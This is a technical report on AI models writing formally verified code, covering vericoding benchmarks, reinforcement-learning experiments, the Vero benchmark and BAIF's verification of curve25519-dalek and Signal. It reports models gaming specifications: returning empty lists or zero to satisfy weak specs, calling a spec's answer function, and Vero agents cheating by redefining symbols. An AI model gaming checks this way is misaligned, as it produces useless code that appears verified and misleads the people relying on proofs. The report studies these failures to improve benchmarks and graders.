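The team tested nine general-purpose models without training them for the task and spent about $25,000 on the experiments. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for BigNum.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
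| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The figures that Tegmark and others usually quote, 82%, 44% and 27%, come from the last row. They are the percentages of tasks solved by at least one of the nine models. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%.

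Models usually had little trouble writing a program and failed on the proof. Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification did not predict difficulty well. A short statement can be very hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

The team also tried adding an English description of each task from Verina, one of the sources. The results were slightly worse on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. For these small tasks, the formal specification apparently gave models enough information to work out what to write.

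### Why the three scores are hard to compare

These percentages don't show which language is best for AI-written code. Dafny's solver finds much of the proof, but in Lean the model has to construct it. People writing Lean see what remains to be proved after every step, whereas these models were shown this only when an attempt failed. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics, with few examples of verified programs.

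In Verus, the model also has to rule out integer overflow, which can't happen with Dafny's unlimited integers. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have been trained on less Verus code.

The tasks also differ. A quarter of the Lean tasks behind the 27% figure use a notation for step-by-step programs that was new at the time, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of those. Without them, the Lean figure would be about 33%. The 27% figure also excludes all 4,006 usable FVAPPS tasks, which make up most of the Lean set. GPT-5 alone solved 38% of these, but the team reported them separately because their weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions.

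Translation errors made some versions of a problem easier than others. One Dafny specification used functions for splitting text into lines and words without defining them. The model that translated it into Verus filled in functions that always return the word "dummy", and replaced the test for valid input with one that accepts anything. Solving the Verus version would therefore not show that a model could solve the original problem.

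### Proving existing code: from 68% to 96%

Tegmark often presents the vericoding results alongside a rise from 68% to 96% in a single year, but those two figures come from DafnyBench, a benchmark that Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and colleagues released in 2024. Its task is easier than vericoding because the model receives a finished program along with the specification. The 782 Dafny programs in the benchmark have had invariants, assertions and other hints removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept each program.

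The 68% was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% is the share of programs that at least one of several models completed in 2025. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. The single-model score therefore rose from 68% to 89%, which still cut failures by about two-thirds. The newer models could also write longer answers, because Bursuc and colleagues had doubled the length limit to suit the way these models reason.

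Bursuc and colleagues also used DafnyBench as a source of vericoding tasks, after deleting the code. The nine models together solved 72% of them. The tasks aren't exactly the same, because the team split large files and dropped some, but the gap suggests that writing a program along with its proof was considerably harder than completing the proof of an existing one.

### When the specification is satisfied by an empty list

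A task from CLEVER, another of the sources, is meant to produce a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification requires the output to be in order. It also requires that, for every number *x*,

*x* is in the output ⇔ (*x* is in the input and the output contains *x* exactly once).

One model returned an empty list every time and proved that this was correct. An empty list contains no numbers, so the left side of the specification is always false. The right side is also always false, because no number occurs in the list exactly once, so the two sides agree. The specification should have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input and stated the condition about duplicates separately.

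The manual check mentioned earlier found faults in roughly a quarter of the specifications, but it covered only five successful solutions per language and source. The faults were unevenly distributed, with many in Verus, so subtracting a quarter from every score would be wrong. Tasks with faulty specifications still measure whether a model can satisfy a formal requirement, but a success on one may produce a useless program.

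### What happened when a model trained on the tasks

Weak specifications do more damage when a model learns from them. Max Tan, who also worked on the benchmark, wrote an MIT master's thesis under Tegmark's supervision about training models with the Dafny verifier, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Tan began with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tasks from the benchmark that were originally Python puzzles. The model wrote eight solutions to each task. A verified solution earned 1 point, a solution that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned nothing. Training then increased the probability of the solutions that scored above the average for their group of eight.

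The average score on tasks that the model hadn't trained on rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But Tan read some of the solutions and found the model exploiting specifications instead of solving the problems, which Tan calls "specification hacking". In a puzzle about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, so the model called that function. The second program is correct, but the model had learned nothing about solving the problem.

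Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem, and how much of the solution they gave away. Only 1,149 passed. Of the 677 tasks adapted from Python puzzles, 196 passed. Tan also rejected tasks for being too easy, so the results don't show that half of the specifications were wrong, but they do suggest that the 82% score for Dafny includes many successes that required little skill.

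The small model did much worse on the filtered tasks. Its average score peaked at 0.247 and had fallen to 0.097 by the end of training. Part of the reason is how this kind of training works. If all eight solutions to a task fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

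1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is about 83% at *p* = 20% but only about 8% at *p* = 1%. Removing the easy tasks made the training results less misleading but gave the model fewer chances to learn.

Tan next trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which could make up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages. Its success rate on tasks outside the training set rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract gives a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's final score, which includes partial credit. Comparing the larger model's success rate before and after training is fairer and shows a larger gain.

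The larger model became better at writing verifiable Dafny, but it hardly learned to use the error messages to repair its code. Tan examined 90 successes on held-out tasks, and 87 of them came on the first attempt. In over half of the training cases where the first attempt failed, the model later returned almost nothing.

### Newer models and real cryptographic code

On short Lean tasks, newer models have made rapid progress without special training. In 2025, the best score by a single model on Verina's 189 Lean tasks was 15.3%. In 2026, Tan gave GPT-5.3 Codex 187 of those tasks, and it solved 117 (62.6%) with feedback from Lean and up to five repairs. Tan also tried a more elaborate system that breaks a proof into smaller goals and works on each separately. It solved 7 of 42 tasks that simpler methods had failed on, at about $43 each.

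Code from a working product has turned out to be harder. In March 2026, Theodore Ehrenborg of BAIF presented a second benchmark based on curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that BAIF is helping to verify. According to Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, people checked its Lean and Verus specifications by hand, which should avoid many of the faults in the first benchmark. For some functions, an expert needs days to write the proof. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs, or 26%. This is higher than its 5.7% on the Lean vericoding tasks, but here the model only had to prove existing code correct.

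Tan built another set of tasks, Dalek-Bench, from the same library. It has 190 main theorems, and the model must also prove the intermediate theorems that lead up to them. A typical task has ten of these, and the largest has 179. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 without access to Lean's tools and 5 with access. The system that breaks proofs into smaller goals solved 2, and it often failed because it spent its budget on unproductive subgoals. GPT-5.3 Codex had solved well over half of the Verina tasks, so skill at proving short programs correct doesn't automatically carry over to a large existing project.

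### Vero: writing and proving whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), from a group outside BAIF based mainly at UC Berkeley, goes further by giving agents 43 software projects to complete in Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The group translated 30 of the projects from popular Python libraries and 13 from programs in Dafny, Verus and Coq, another proof assistant. The functions in each project depend on one another, so changing one can break proofs elsewhere. An agent gets credit for a project only if it proves every specification, since any unproved one could hide a bug.

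Each agent had 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting completed 2 each. Ye and colleagues also ran a version in which the code already existed and the agents only had to prove it correct. The best agent completed 25 projects in this version. There were ten projects that no agent completed in either version.

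The time limit may explain some of the difference, because the Claude models were still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ran out. Agents with more resources have proved properties of much larger bodies of code, including the 123 open-source libraries that Claude worked on for Anthropic and Theorem. *Vero* is therefore better evidence of where agents struggle than of the most they can do.

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, and its failures were clustered. In many of the unfinished projects, a group of specifications depended on the same few missing invariants, and without them the agent could prove none of the group. If the failures had occurred independently, the agent's chance of completing a project of average size, 63 specifications, would have been about 1 in 5,000 (0.873⁶³).

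Successful agents built a shared library of lemmas as they worked. In completed projects where the agent also wrote the code, lemmas typically made up almost three-quarters of the proof text. The other agents succeeded about 84% of the time on specifications that the best agent had proved without lemmas, but only about 51% of the time on those where it had needed a chain of at least four lemmas, each depending on the one before.

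Letting agents write the code helped in some cases. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and across those runs the agents proved all 250 specifications. With the original algorithms, the same agents proved 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, and none of the specifications covered speed. But most agents settled on their code early and kept working on the proofs, even when changing the code might have made the proofs easier.

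Cheating has also become more sophisticated. Ye and colleagues' grader checks for new meanings given to familiar symbols, like the redefined plus sign described earlier, and for a Lean feature that lets a programmer prove theorems about one version of a function and run another. Of the specifications that the best agent failed, the grader rejected 14% as cheating.

Ye and colleagues also gave agents a way to report some bad specifications. In *Vero*, each specification is a statement about any possible implementation, so an agent can try to prove that no implementation satisfies it, or that two specifications conflict. For example, a program can't start new bank accounts both at zero and with a $5 bonus, although it could do either alone. If the project came with code, the agent could instead prove that the code violates its specification. Lean checks all these proofs. The researchers used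 the method while building the benchmark and found several errors that human reviewers had missed.

This catches requirements that are impossible to meet, but not ones that are too easy. An empty list satisfies CLEVER's faulty specification for removing duplicates, so an agent would have nothing to disprove. Ye and colleagues still had to review every specification by hand.

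## Verifying a Rust cryptography library with VeriLib

BAIF's second benchmark is based on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that was written for speed and was already widely used when BAIF began to verify it. Signal and the anonymity network Tor both rely on it. BAIF is verifying the library twice, once with Verus, with the proofs in the same files as the Rust code, and once in Lean, after translating the code with Aeneas. To keep track of both efforts, BAIF is also building VeriLib, a website and set of tools that show which functions have proofs and what those proofs assume.

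The library does arithmetic on Curve25519, an elliptic curve. Adding two points on the curve gives a third, so a program can multiply a point by a whole number *n* by adding the point to itself repeatedly. Nobody knows a practical way to recover *n* from the result when *n* is large. Two people can therefore agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each multiplies the same public point by a secret number and sends the result to the other. Each then multiplies the point they receive by their own secret number, and both get the same point. This depends on correct arithmetic with very large numbers.

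### Reducing a large number

The coordinates of these points are whole numbers modulo *p* = 2^255 − 19, meaning that only the remainder after division by *p* matters. They are too big for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece. In *field.rs*, lovecruft and de Valence, the library's original authors, therefore split each number into five 64-bit parts, *a*₀ to *a*₄, which stand for

*a*₀ + 2^51·*a*₁ + 2^102·*a*₂ + 2^153·*a*₃ + 2^204·*a*₄.

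Each part needs only 51 bits, and the 13 spare bits let the program add several numbers before carrying. According to curve25519-dalek's *Struct curve25519_dalek::backend::serial::u64::field::FieldElement51*, the parts may grow up to 2^54 between reductions.

Reduction makes the parts small again. The function first splits every part into a carry *c*ᵢ and a remainder *r*ᵢ, so that *a*ᵢ = 2^51·*c*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ, with *r*ᵢ below 2^51. It then moves each carry one place up:

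*b*₀ = *r*₀ + 19*c*₄, and *b*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ₋₁ for *i* = 1 to 4.

Moving a carry from *a*₀ to *a*₁ leaves the total unchanged, because one unit of *a*₁ equals 2^51 units of *a*₀. The same is true of the next three carries. The last carry represents 2^255·*c*₄, and there is no sixth part to hold it, so the function adds 19*c*₄ to the first part instead. Because 2^255 = *p* + 19, this lowers the total by 2^255·*c*₄ − 19*c*₄ = *c*₄·*p*, which leaves the value modulo *p* unchanged.

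Suppose *a*₀ = 2^51 + 5, *a*₁ = 7, *a*₂ = *a*₃ = 0 and *a*₄ = 3·2^51 + 1. The carry from *a*₀ is 1 and the carry from *a*₄ is 3. The output is *b*₀ = 5 + 19·3 = 62, *b*₁ = 7 + 1 = 8, *b*₂ = *b*₃ = 0 and *b*₄ = 1. The total falls by 3*p*.

The output parts are also below 2^52. Every input part is below 2^64, so no carry exceeds 2^13 − 1 = 8,191. The largest possible output part is *b*₀, which is at most (2^51 − 1) + 19·8,191 = 2^51 + 155,628.

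Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, a talk with BAIF colleagues in Paris, used a function of this kind to explain what a specification contains. It has no preconditions, so it must work for any input, and it has three postconditions. Slightly simplified, the theorem could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem reduce_spec (a : Array U64 5) :
    ∃ b, reduce a = ok b ∧
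      (∀ i < 5, b[i] < 2^52) ∧
      value b % p = value a % p ∧
      value b < 2 * p
```

In English, the function always finishes without an error, each output part is below 2^52, the value modulo *p* is unchanged, and the whole output is less than 2*p*. The last condition holds because the remainders add up to less than 2^255 and the carries add less than 2^218.

As with sorting, no single condition is enough. A function that always returned zero would meet the size limits, and one that returned its input unchanged would preserve the value modulo *p*.

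The theorem does not require a unique answer. For example, 0 and *p* both represent zero but have different parts. This later caused trouble in one of BAIF's proofs.

### Verus: proofs beside the code

With Verus, the developers write the specification next to the Rust function and the proof inside the function, and the compiler leaves both out of the compiled program. Much of the proof helps Z3, the solver Verus uses, connect different descriptions of the same thing. For instance, the Rust code finds a carry by shifting a part 51 bits to the right, while the specification uses division by 2^51. The developers prove a lemma that the two give the same result and call it where Z3 needs it.

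The best record of this work is *Add spec-taxonomy.toml and standardize axiom justification types*, a GitHub change request by the BAIF developer astefano that includes the project's log from January to March 2026. It shows how the bounds on one function affect others. The developers had specified that the coordinates of a point have parts below 2^54. Doubling a point adds two coordinates and squares the sum, whose parts could reach 2^55, but the squaring function requires parts below 2^54. Verus rejected this, so the developers lowered the bound for points to 2^52, which keeps the parts of the sum below 2^53.

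The developers also had to repair proofs that broke when they moved to newer versions of Verus and Z3 in early 2026. They first set Verus to assume every lemma without proof, and it reported 734 items verified with no errors. They then restored the proofs a few files at a time until the total passed 1,200. This supports de Moura's complaint that solver-based proofs are fragile. It also shows that a report of "no errors" means little unless somebody has checked what Verus was set to assume.

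By 22 March, Verus was reporting 1,910 verified items and no errors. That total includes helper lemmas, and the log doesn't separately count the library functions that BAIF has proved correct. Some functions were still unproved, including parts of Lizard, a module that hides short messages inside curve points.

The proofs also depended on 48 axioms, down from 52 earlier in the year. BAIF sorts them by the reason for believing them, such as a published standard, a research paper or a test. Some are ordinary cryptographic assumptions, for instance that a hash function's output looks random. Others are mathematical facts that the team has not finished proving in Verus. Astefano and colleagues turned more than ten axioms into proved lemmas and compared the rest with theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), which already include much of the mathematics.

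Anyone relying on the result has to trust those axioms as well as Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler, the specifications and the hardware. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* also doesn't cover side channels, such as differences in running time that might reveal a key. The library's developers designed it to avoid such differences, but these proofs, unlike the constant-time proofs in Verified Garbage, don't establish that it does.

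BAIF also changes some of the code to make it easier to verify. In one function, the developers replaced a multiplication that deliberately discards overflow and ran tests to check that both versions gave the same results. They keep the original lines in comments so readers can compare the two. The proofs therefore apply to BAIF's copy of curve25519-dalek, and users of the published library have to trust that the edits did not change the code's behavior.

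### Lean: translating the code with Aeneas

Lean can't process Rust code, so BAIF first uses Aeneas to translate each function into a Lean function that should behave the same way. `reduce` changes its five parts in place, as Rust code often does, but Lean functions don't change their inputs, so the translated function returns five new parts. This translation is possible because Rust's rules prevent one piece of code from changing data while another is using it. The translation also represents crashes and infinite loops, which is why the theorem above has to state that `reduce` returns `ok`.

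The developers then state a theorem about the translated function and prove it with tactics, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. Unlike with Verus, nobody has to trust Z3, and the proofs can use Mathlib's theorems about algebra and number theory. However, the theorem is about Aeneas's translation, so if Aeneas mistranslated a function, Lean could accept a proof of a theorem that might not hold for the original Rust code. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek* describes work on proving Aeneas sound as ongoing.

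The library calls some functions that are outside the translated code. BAIF writes their definitions and specifications by hand in separate files, and an error there could undermine every proof that uses them. Aeneas can't handle all the original Rust yet, so the developers sometimes edit the source first and record the changes in a file. An automatic check confirms that this record is up to date. Another check was meant to confirm that nobody had altered Aeneas's output by hand, but the project had not yet switched it on.

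| | Verus | Lean through Aeneas |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the proof | Verus and Z3 | Lean's kernel |
| Translation to trust | None before compilation | Aeneas |
| Other assumptions | 48 axioms in March 2026, and trusted descriptions of outside functions | Handwritten definitions and specifications of outside functions |
| Changes to the Rust code | Some, with the original in comments | Some, listed in a separate file |
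| Needed either way | Specifications, Rust compiler, hardware | Specifications, Rust compiler, hardware |

BAIF's Lean project tracks each function through four stages: translated, described in ordinary language, formally specified and proved. The build accepts files containing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, because unfinished work is normal. Reservoir's *Curve25519Dalek* (2026) lists one numbered release, version 0.1.0 from 13 February 2026. The project uses Lean 4.25.2, which still has the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, so users should recheck the proofs with a newer kernel. The 190 main theorems in Tan's Dalek-Bench give a rough idea of the project's size.

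Microsoft uses the same combination of Rust, Aeneas, Lean and AI agents for SymCrypt, its cryptography library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified code for the hash function SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, a key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. This is good evidence that the approach works outside BAIF. But SymCrypt's developers have an easier job in one respect, because they are writing new code and can choose a style that Aeneas handles well.

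### Code the proofs do not cover

The Lean project covers selected functions from the library's "serial" version for 64-bit processors, and the Verus work also concentrates on serial code. But curve25519-dalek's *Crate curve25519_dalek* explains that on 64-bit Intel-type computers, the library normally uses a faster version, built on instructions that process several numbers at once, and uses the serial version only if the processor lacks those instructions. Many desktop computers and servers will therefore run some code that BAIF has not verified, even if both projects are finished. The fast version is only for Intel-type chips, so phones with Arm processors use the serial one.

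The library already offers another version, called "fiat", with formally verified arithmetic from the Fiat Crypto project, but users have to select it themselves. The verification covers operations on large numbers like those in the example above. BAIF's contribution is mainly to work on the code users get by default and to also prove the functions built on those operations, such as multiplying a point by a secret number.

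Differences between versions of the code can cause failures. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found thirteen vulnerabilities in two other cryptography libraries whose developers had advertised them as formally verified. Nine were in parts without proofs. One was a byte-order mismatch between versions that caused decryption failures in Signal's newest encryption protocol. Kobeissi blames poor communication about where the verified code ends.

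### What people and AI agents do

In the workflow described in Tegmark's talk, people write the specifications, AI coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks that the proofs are correct. People then check that the proofs are readable, fast and easy to maintain. This last check matters because someone will have to repair the proofs when the code, Lean or Z3 changes.

The Verus log illustrates what such a review involves. Claude is listed as a co-author of many of the changes, and the developers also used Copilot and the AI code editor Cursor. In one case, they removed about 460 lines of lemmas by finding a more direct argument for a bound. In another, Z3 kept exceeding its resource limit because it was applying general statements too often. A change that Claude co-wrote hid a definition from Z3 and cut these applications from 13,880 to 4,704. The team later got the same benefit with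 much less code by limiting where Z3 could use certain lemmas.

In practice, the division is less strict than Tegmark describes. Claude is also a co-author of changes that add specifications, although the log doesn't show which lines it wrote. This isn't necessarily a problem if someone reads every specification carefully, but it makes that reading more important.

BAIF has turned some of what it learned into "skills", which are instruction files that a coding agent reads before starting a task. One helps with writing specifications for Verus. Another helps with proofs, for example by telling the agent how to extract useful error messages and keep Z3 from doing unnecessary work. The developers update the skills after difficult proofs, and in March they removed the references to curve25519-dalek from the specification skill so that other Verus projects could use it. BAIF hasn't published a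 comparison of agents with and without these skills, so it's hard to say how much they help.

### Faults in the specifications

The most instructive faults in the Verus log are in BAIF's own specifications and axioms. The log contains no report of a bug in curve25519-dalek itself, and Tegmark announced none in his talk.

One fault concerned a function that finds the inverses of many numbers at once. The inverse of *A* is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *A*, and zero has none. The specification was supposed to have two parts: if *A* is not zero, the output is its inverse, and if *A* is zero, the output follows a separate rule. The author left out some brackets, and Verus read it as

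*A* ≠ 0 ⇒ ((the output is the inverse and *A* = 0) ⇒ the rule for zero holds).

If *A* is zero, the first condition fails, and if *A* is not zero, the inner condition fails. Either way, the whole statement is automatically true, whatever the output. After adding the brackets, the developers had to extend the proof because the statement was no longer automatically true.

Another fault arose because 0 and *p* stand for the same number. An axiom about decoding points implied that two points with equal coordinates were stored identically. This was false because the same coordinate can be stored as different parts. The developers removed the axiom and the part of the specification that depended on it.

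Ordinary tests exposed a third fault. An axiom stated that a certain calculation always produces a point on the curve, but when the developers ran the calculation on examples, it did so in only one of two cases. They restricted the axiom to that case. BAIF now tests many of its axioms this way, which can reveal a false axiom with little effort but can't prove that an axiom is true. It deletes a test once someone has proved the axiom.

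### VeriLib and its trust pages

Whether a function is verified also depends on the functions it calls. For instance, multiplication ends with a reduction, so a proof about multiplication may depend on the theorem about `reduce`. If that theorem contains a `sorry`, neither function is fully verified. These dependencies are hard to track by hand in a library with hundreds of functions in two languages.

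VeriLib collects the information with small programs called probes:

- **probe-rust** lists the Rust functions and records which ones call which others. The result is a call graph.
- **probe-verus** does the same for code with Verus annotations, and adds each function's specification and whether Verus has verified it.
- **probe-lean** builds a Lean project, records which definitions and theorems depend on which others, and looks for `sorry`.
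- **probe-aeneas** matches each Rust function with its Lean translation.

Matching is hard because the two versions of a function can have different names and be in different files. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *probe-aeneas* first looks for an exact match between full names. If there isn't one, it looks for a function from the same source file with the same short name, and then for one that covers some of the same lines. The less exact methods could occasionally pair the wrong functions, and VeriLib would then show a proof beside unrelated code. The foundation has also written a checker that compares the probes' output with the source code, which should catch some mistakes.

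All the probes use the same data format, so another program can merge their results. When one probe finds a call to a function it can't read, it leaves a placeholder. The merge program replaces the placeholder with data from a probe that can read the function, and adds links between each Rust function and its translation. A user can then follow the links from a piece of Rust code to its Lean theorem and everything that theorem relies on. A separate viewer, *scip-callgraph*, shows the connections between functions, files or packages and calculates how complex the Verus specifications and proofs are.

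VeriLib's trust pages are for people deciding whether to rely on a library. They list every `sorry`, axiom and `admit` (Verus's way of accepting a statement without proof) and give a reason for each. Readers can then distinguish a proof that assumes a well-known cryptographic hypothesis from one with a gap that somebody still needs to fill. This answers much of Kobeissi's complaint about poor communication. But the faulty specification for inverses contained no `sorry` or axiom, so a trust page would not have flagged it.

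The underlying data can also be wrong. An early script for tracking progress found the word "assume" in a comment and marked a finished function as unproved. Probe-verus later made a similar mistake with old code left in a comment. Both errors understated how much of the library was verified, which is safer than overstating it.

BAIF also records its Verus results on Ethereum, a public blockchain. After a verification run, it publishes the exact version of the code, the number of verified functions and a short fingerprint of the results file. Someone who downloads the file later can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it. The blockchain doesn't check the proofs, though, so the entry is useful only as a dated record of what BAIF reported.

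In April 2026, Tegmark showed trust pages for three other projects: a verified system for storing data across several computers, a Microsoft program for keeping logs in persistent memory, and lean-zip, Morrison's verified version of zlib. BAIF also uses VeriLib to organize its work on Signal's code. Tegmark's list of collaborators includes people at Microsoft, Google, Stanford and several other universities and companies, but it doesn't show whether any of them use VeriLib for their own projects.

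## Signal and WireGuard: two attempts to verify deployed software

Even a complete proof of curve25519-dalek would show only that some of Signal's arithmetic is right. Whether an eavesdropper can read a message also depends on how two phones agree on their keys and when they replace them. Signal, BAIF and the Lean FRO launched Signal Shot at a workshop in Paris on 20 April 2026 to try to prove that part as well. They want to verify in Lean both the Signal protocol, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people, and the Rust code that implements it.

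Accounts of the launch differ slightly on how much of Signal this includes. De Moura described the target as the protocol "and its Rust implementation". In *Software Verification in Lean*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) described it as a challenge to verify the protocol and the Signal app. Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, a verification company that co-hosted the workshop. The plan BAIF presented at the launch covers only the libraries underneath the app, not its screens, notifications or stored files.

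High Voltage is a smaller project with a similar purpose. It covers about 1,200 lines of C code from the Linux version of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections.

### Why the protocol and the code need separate proofs

A protocol is a set of rules for what two phones send each other and how they calculate their keys. Signal's protocol starts a conversation with a handshake called PQXDH. After that, a "ratchet" keeps replacing the key. In simplified form, each new key is

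*k*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*k*ₙ, *s*ₙ),

where *s*ₙ is a fresh secret that the phones have just agreed on, and *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A thief who steals *k*ₙ₊₁ can't recover *k*ₙ, so older messages stay private. This is forward secrecy. The thief also can't calculate *k*ₙ₊₂ without the next fresh secret, so later messages become private again. This is post-compromise security.

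To prove such properties, researchers describe the protocol abstractly, together with an attacker who can read, block and alter everything on the network. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* gives a small example using an older version of the handshake. Verifpal is a teaching tool from the firm, which belongs to Nadim Kobeissi, who wrote *Verification Theatre*. It checked whether each of three messages stayed secret and whether each came from its apparent sender. If the phones start with each other's genuine identity keys, five of the six properties hold, and the messages stay secret even if both long-term keys leak afterwards. The exception is that Bob can't be sure at first that Alice's opening message is from her, which is a known drawback of letting people write to someone who is offline. If the attacker can swap the identity keys, all six properties fail.

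A protocol can protect messages poorly even if every function in its code meets its specification. While designing its newest ratchet, Signal considered letting a phone prepare several future keys at once. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) reports that this produced fresh secrets faster. But an attacker who broke into the phone would find the material for several future keys, and in Signal's simulations a single break-in exposed more messages.

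Code that implements a sound protocol can also have bugs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes one in hpke-rs, a library that Signal's cryptography package depends on. The library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption method must never use the same number twice with one key, because an attacker could then read or forge messages. A counter in an abstract protocol model can grow without limit, so a proof about the model would not reveal the bug.

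### The planned stages

Tegmark and colleagues presented this plan at the launch:

| Stage | Task | Parts of Signal named in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Model the protocols and attackers, and prove security properties | PQXDH, Double Ratchet, SPQR, continuous key agreement, basic cryptography, credentials |
| 1B | Translate Rust functions with Aeneas and prove them correct | libsignal-core, libsignal-protocol, signal-crypto, spqr |
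| 2 | Connect the protocol proofs to the function proofs | |
| 3A | Verify session management | |
| 3B | Verify how the protocols work in combination | |

People can work on stages 1A and 1B at the same time. For PQXDH, BAIF planned the proof with Verso Blueprint, a Lean FRO tool that shows which definitions and lemmas depend on which others. For the code, BAIF began with functions it considered "shovel-ready" and asked volunteers to fill in specifications and proofs.

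Several of these functions do the arithmetic for SPQR, the Sparse Post Quantum Ratchet, which Signal announced in October 2025. SPQR is meant to resist quantum computers, but its public keys are 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 in the older ratchet. Signal therefore splits each key into 37 chunks and attaches one to each message. It uses an erasure code, which generates as many extra chunks as necessary and lets the recipient rebuild the key from any 37. If Signal sent the same 37 chunks in rotation, an attacker could block the exchange by always deleting the third.

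For example, a message of two numbers, 3 and 5, defines the line through the points (0, 3) and (1, 5), which is *y* = 3 + 2*x*. The next points on the line have heights 7, 9 and 11, and these are the extra chunks. Any two points determine the line, so a recipient who gets only the 7 (at *x* = 2) and the 11 (at *x* = 4) can find the slope of 2, follow the line back to *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and recover 3 and 5. Longer messages need polynomials instead of lines, and SPQR uses a number system in which every result fits in the same fixed amount of storage. The functions BAIF offered to volunteers include adding, subtracting and multiplying in this system. They are sensible places to start because algebra supplies a clear specification.

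By Stage 2, the project would have a theorem that the abstract protocol is secure and many theorems about individual functions, but nothing to connect them. The missing theorem is that the program does only what the protocol model allows. Since the security proof covers everything the model allows, it would then cover the program too. The model also has to include whatever an attacker can observe, such as running times.

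A real phone also keeps conversations open for years, and some of its contacts have older versions of the app. SPQR therefore lets two phones fall back to the older ratchet if one of them doesn't support the new one. An attacker might try to force this by deleting the SPQR data from a message. Signal defends against this by authenticating that data along with the rest of the message and allowing the fallback only during the first exchange. A proof about session management would have to cover rules like these. Composition matters because Signal runs the old and new ratchets side by side, a combination it calls the Triple Ratchet, and mixes their keys so that an attacker should have to break both.

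### Earlier proofs about Signal

Stage 1A repeats some work that researchers had already done with other tools. Kobeissi analyzed a model of Signal in 2016 with ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker. After Signal published PQXDH in 2023, Cryspen, Charlie Jacomme of the French institute Inria and Signal's Rolfe Schmidt analyzed it with ProVerif and CryptoVerif. They used ProVerif to produce a symbolic proof, which assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. They then used CryptoVerif to produce a more realistic computational proof, which treats messages as strings of bits and shows that an attacker's chance of success is tiny unless the attacker can break one of the underlying methods, such as the elliptic curve.

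Signal and Cryspen used verification while designing SPQR. Signal's engineers built around a dozen candidate protocols and modeled them in ProVerif as they went. Bhargavan (2025) explains in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen helped write the first models, and the engineers could then change and maintain them on their own.

They also proved properties of the Rust code. A tool called hax translates the code into F*, another proof language, each time a developer submits a change. The proofs show that core functions are correct and that the whole SPQR package never panics, meaning it never deliberately stops because of an error. Signal's developers had added many assertions that crash the app if an expected condition is false, and the proofs show that none of these assertions can fail.

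If a change breaks a proof, the build fails until the developer fixes the problem. According to Connell and Schmidt, this usually means adding a condition to a function or returning an error when a value is out of range. Their experience suggests that proofs don't have to stop developers from changing a product's code, though SPQR was only just reaching users when they wrote.

Connell and Schmidt end their post on SPQR by saying "Its code has been formally verified". Bhargavan is more careful, writing that the proofs "only cover the core of the new SPQR code" and that verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away". The link between the protocol and the program was also informal, since Signal's engineers wrote the Rust code to closely resemble the ProVerif models so that a person could compare them. Stage 2 of Signal Shot would replace that comparison with a theorem.

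### The errors in libcrux

SPQR gets its quantum-resistant key exchange, ML-KEM, from Cryspen's library libcrux. In October 2025, Bhargavan said this code was formally verified for functional correctness and other properties. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related Cryspen libraries, including the counter that returned to zero.

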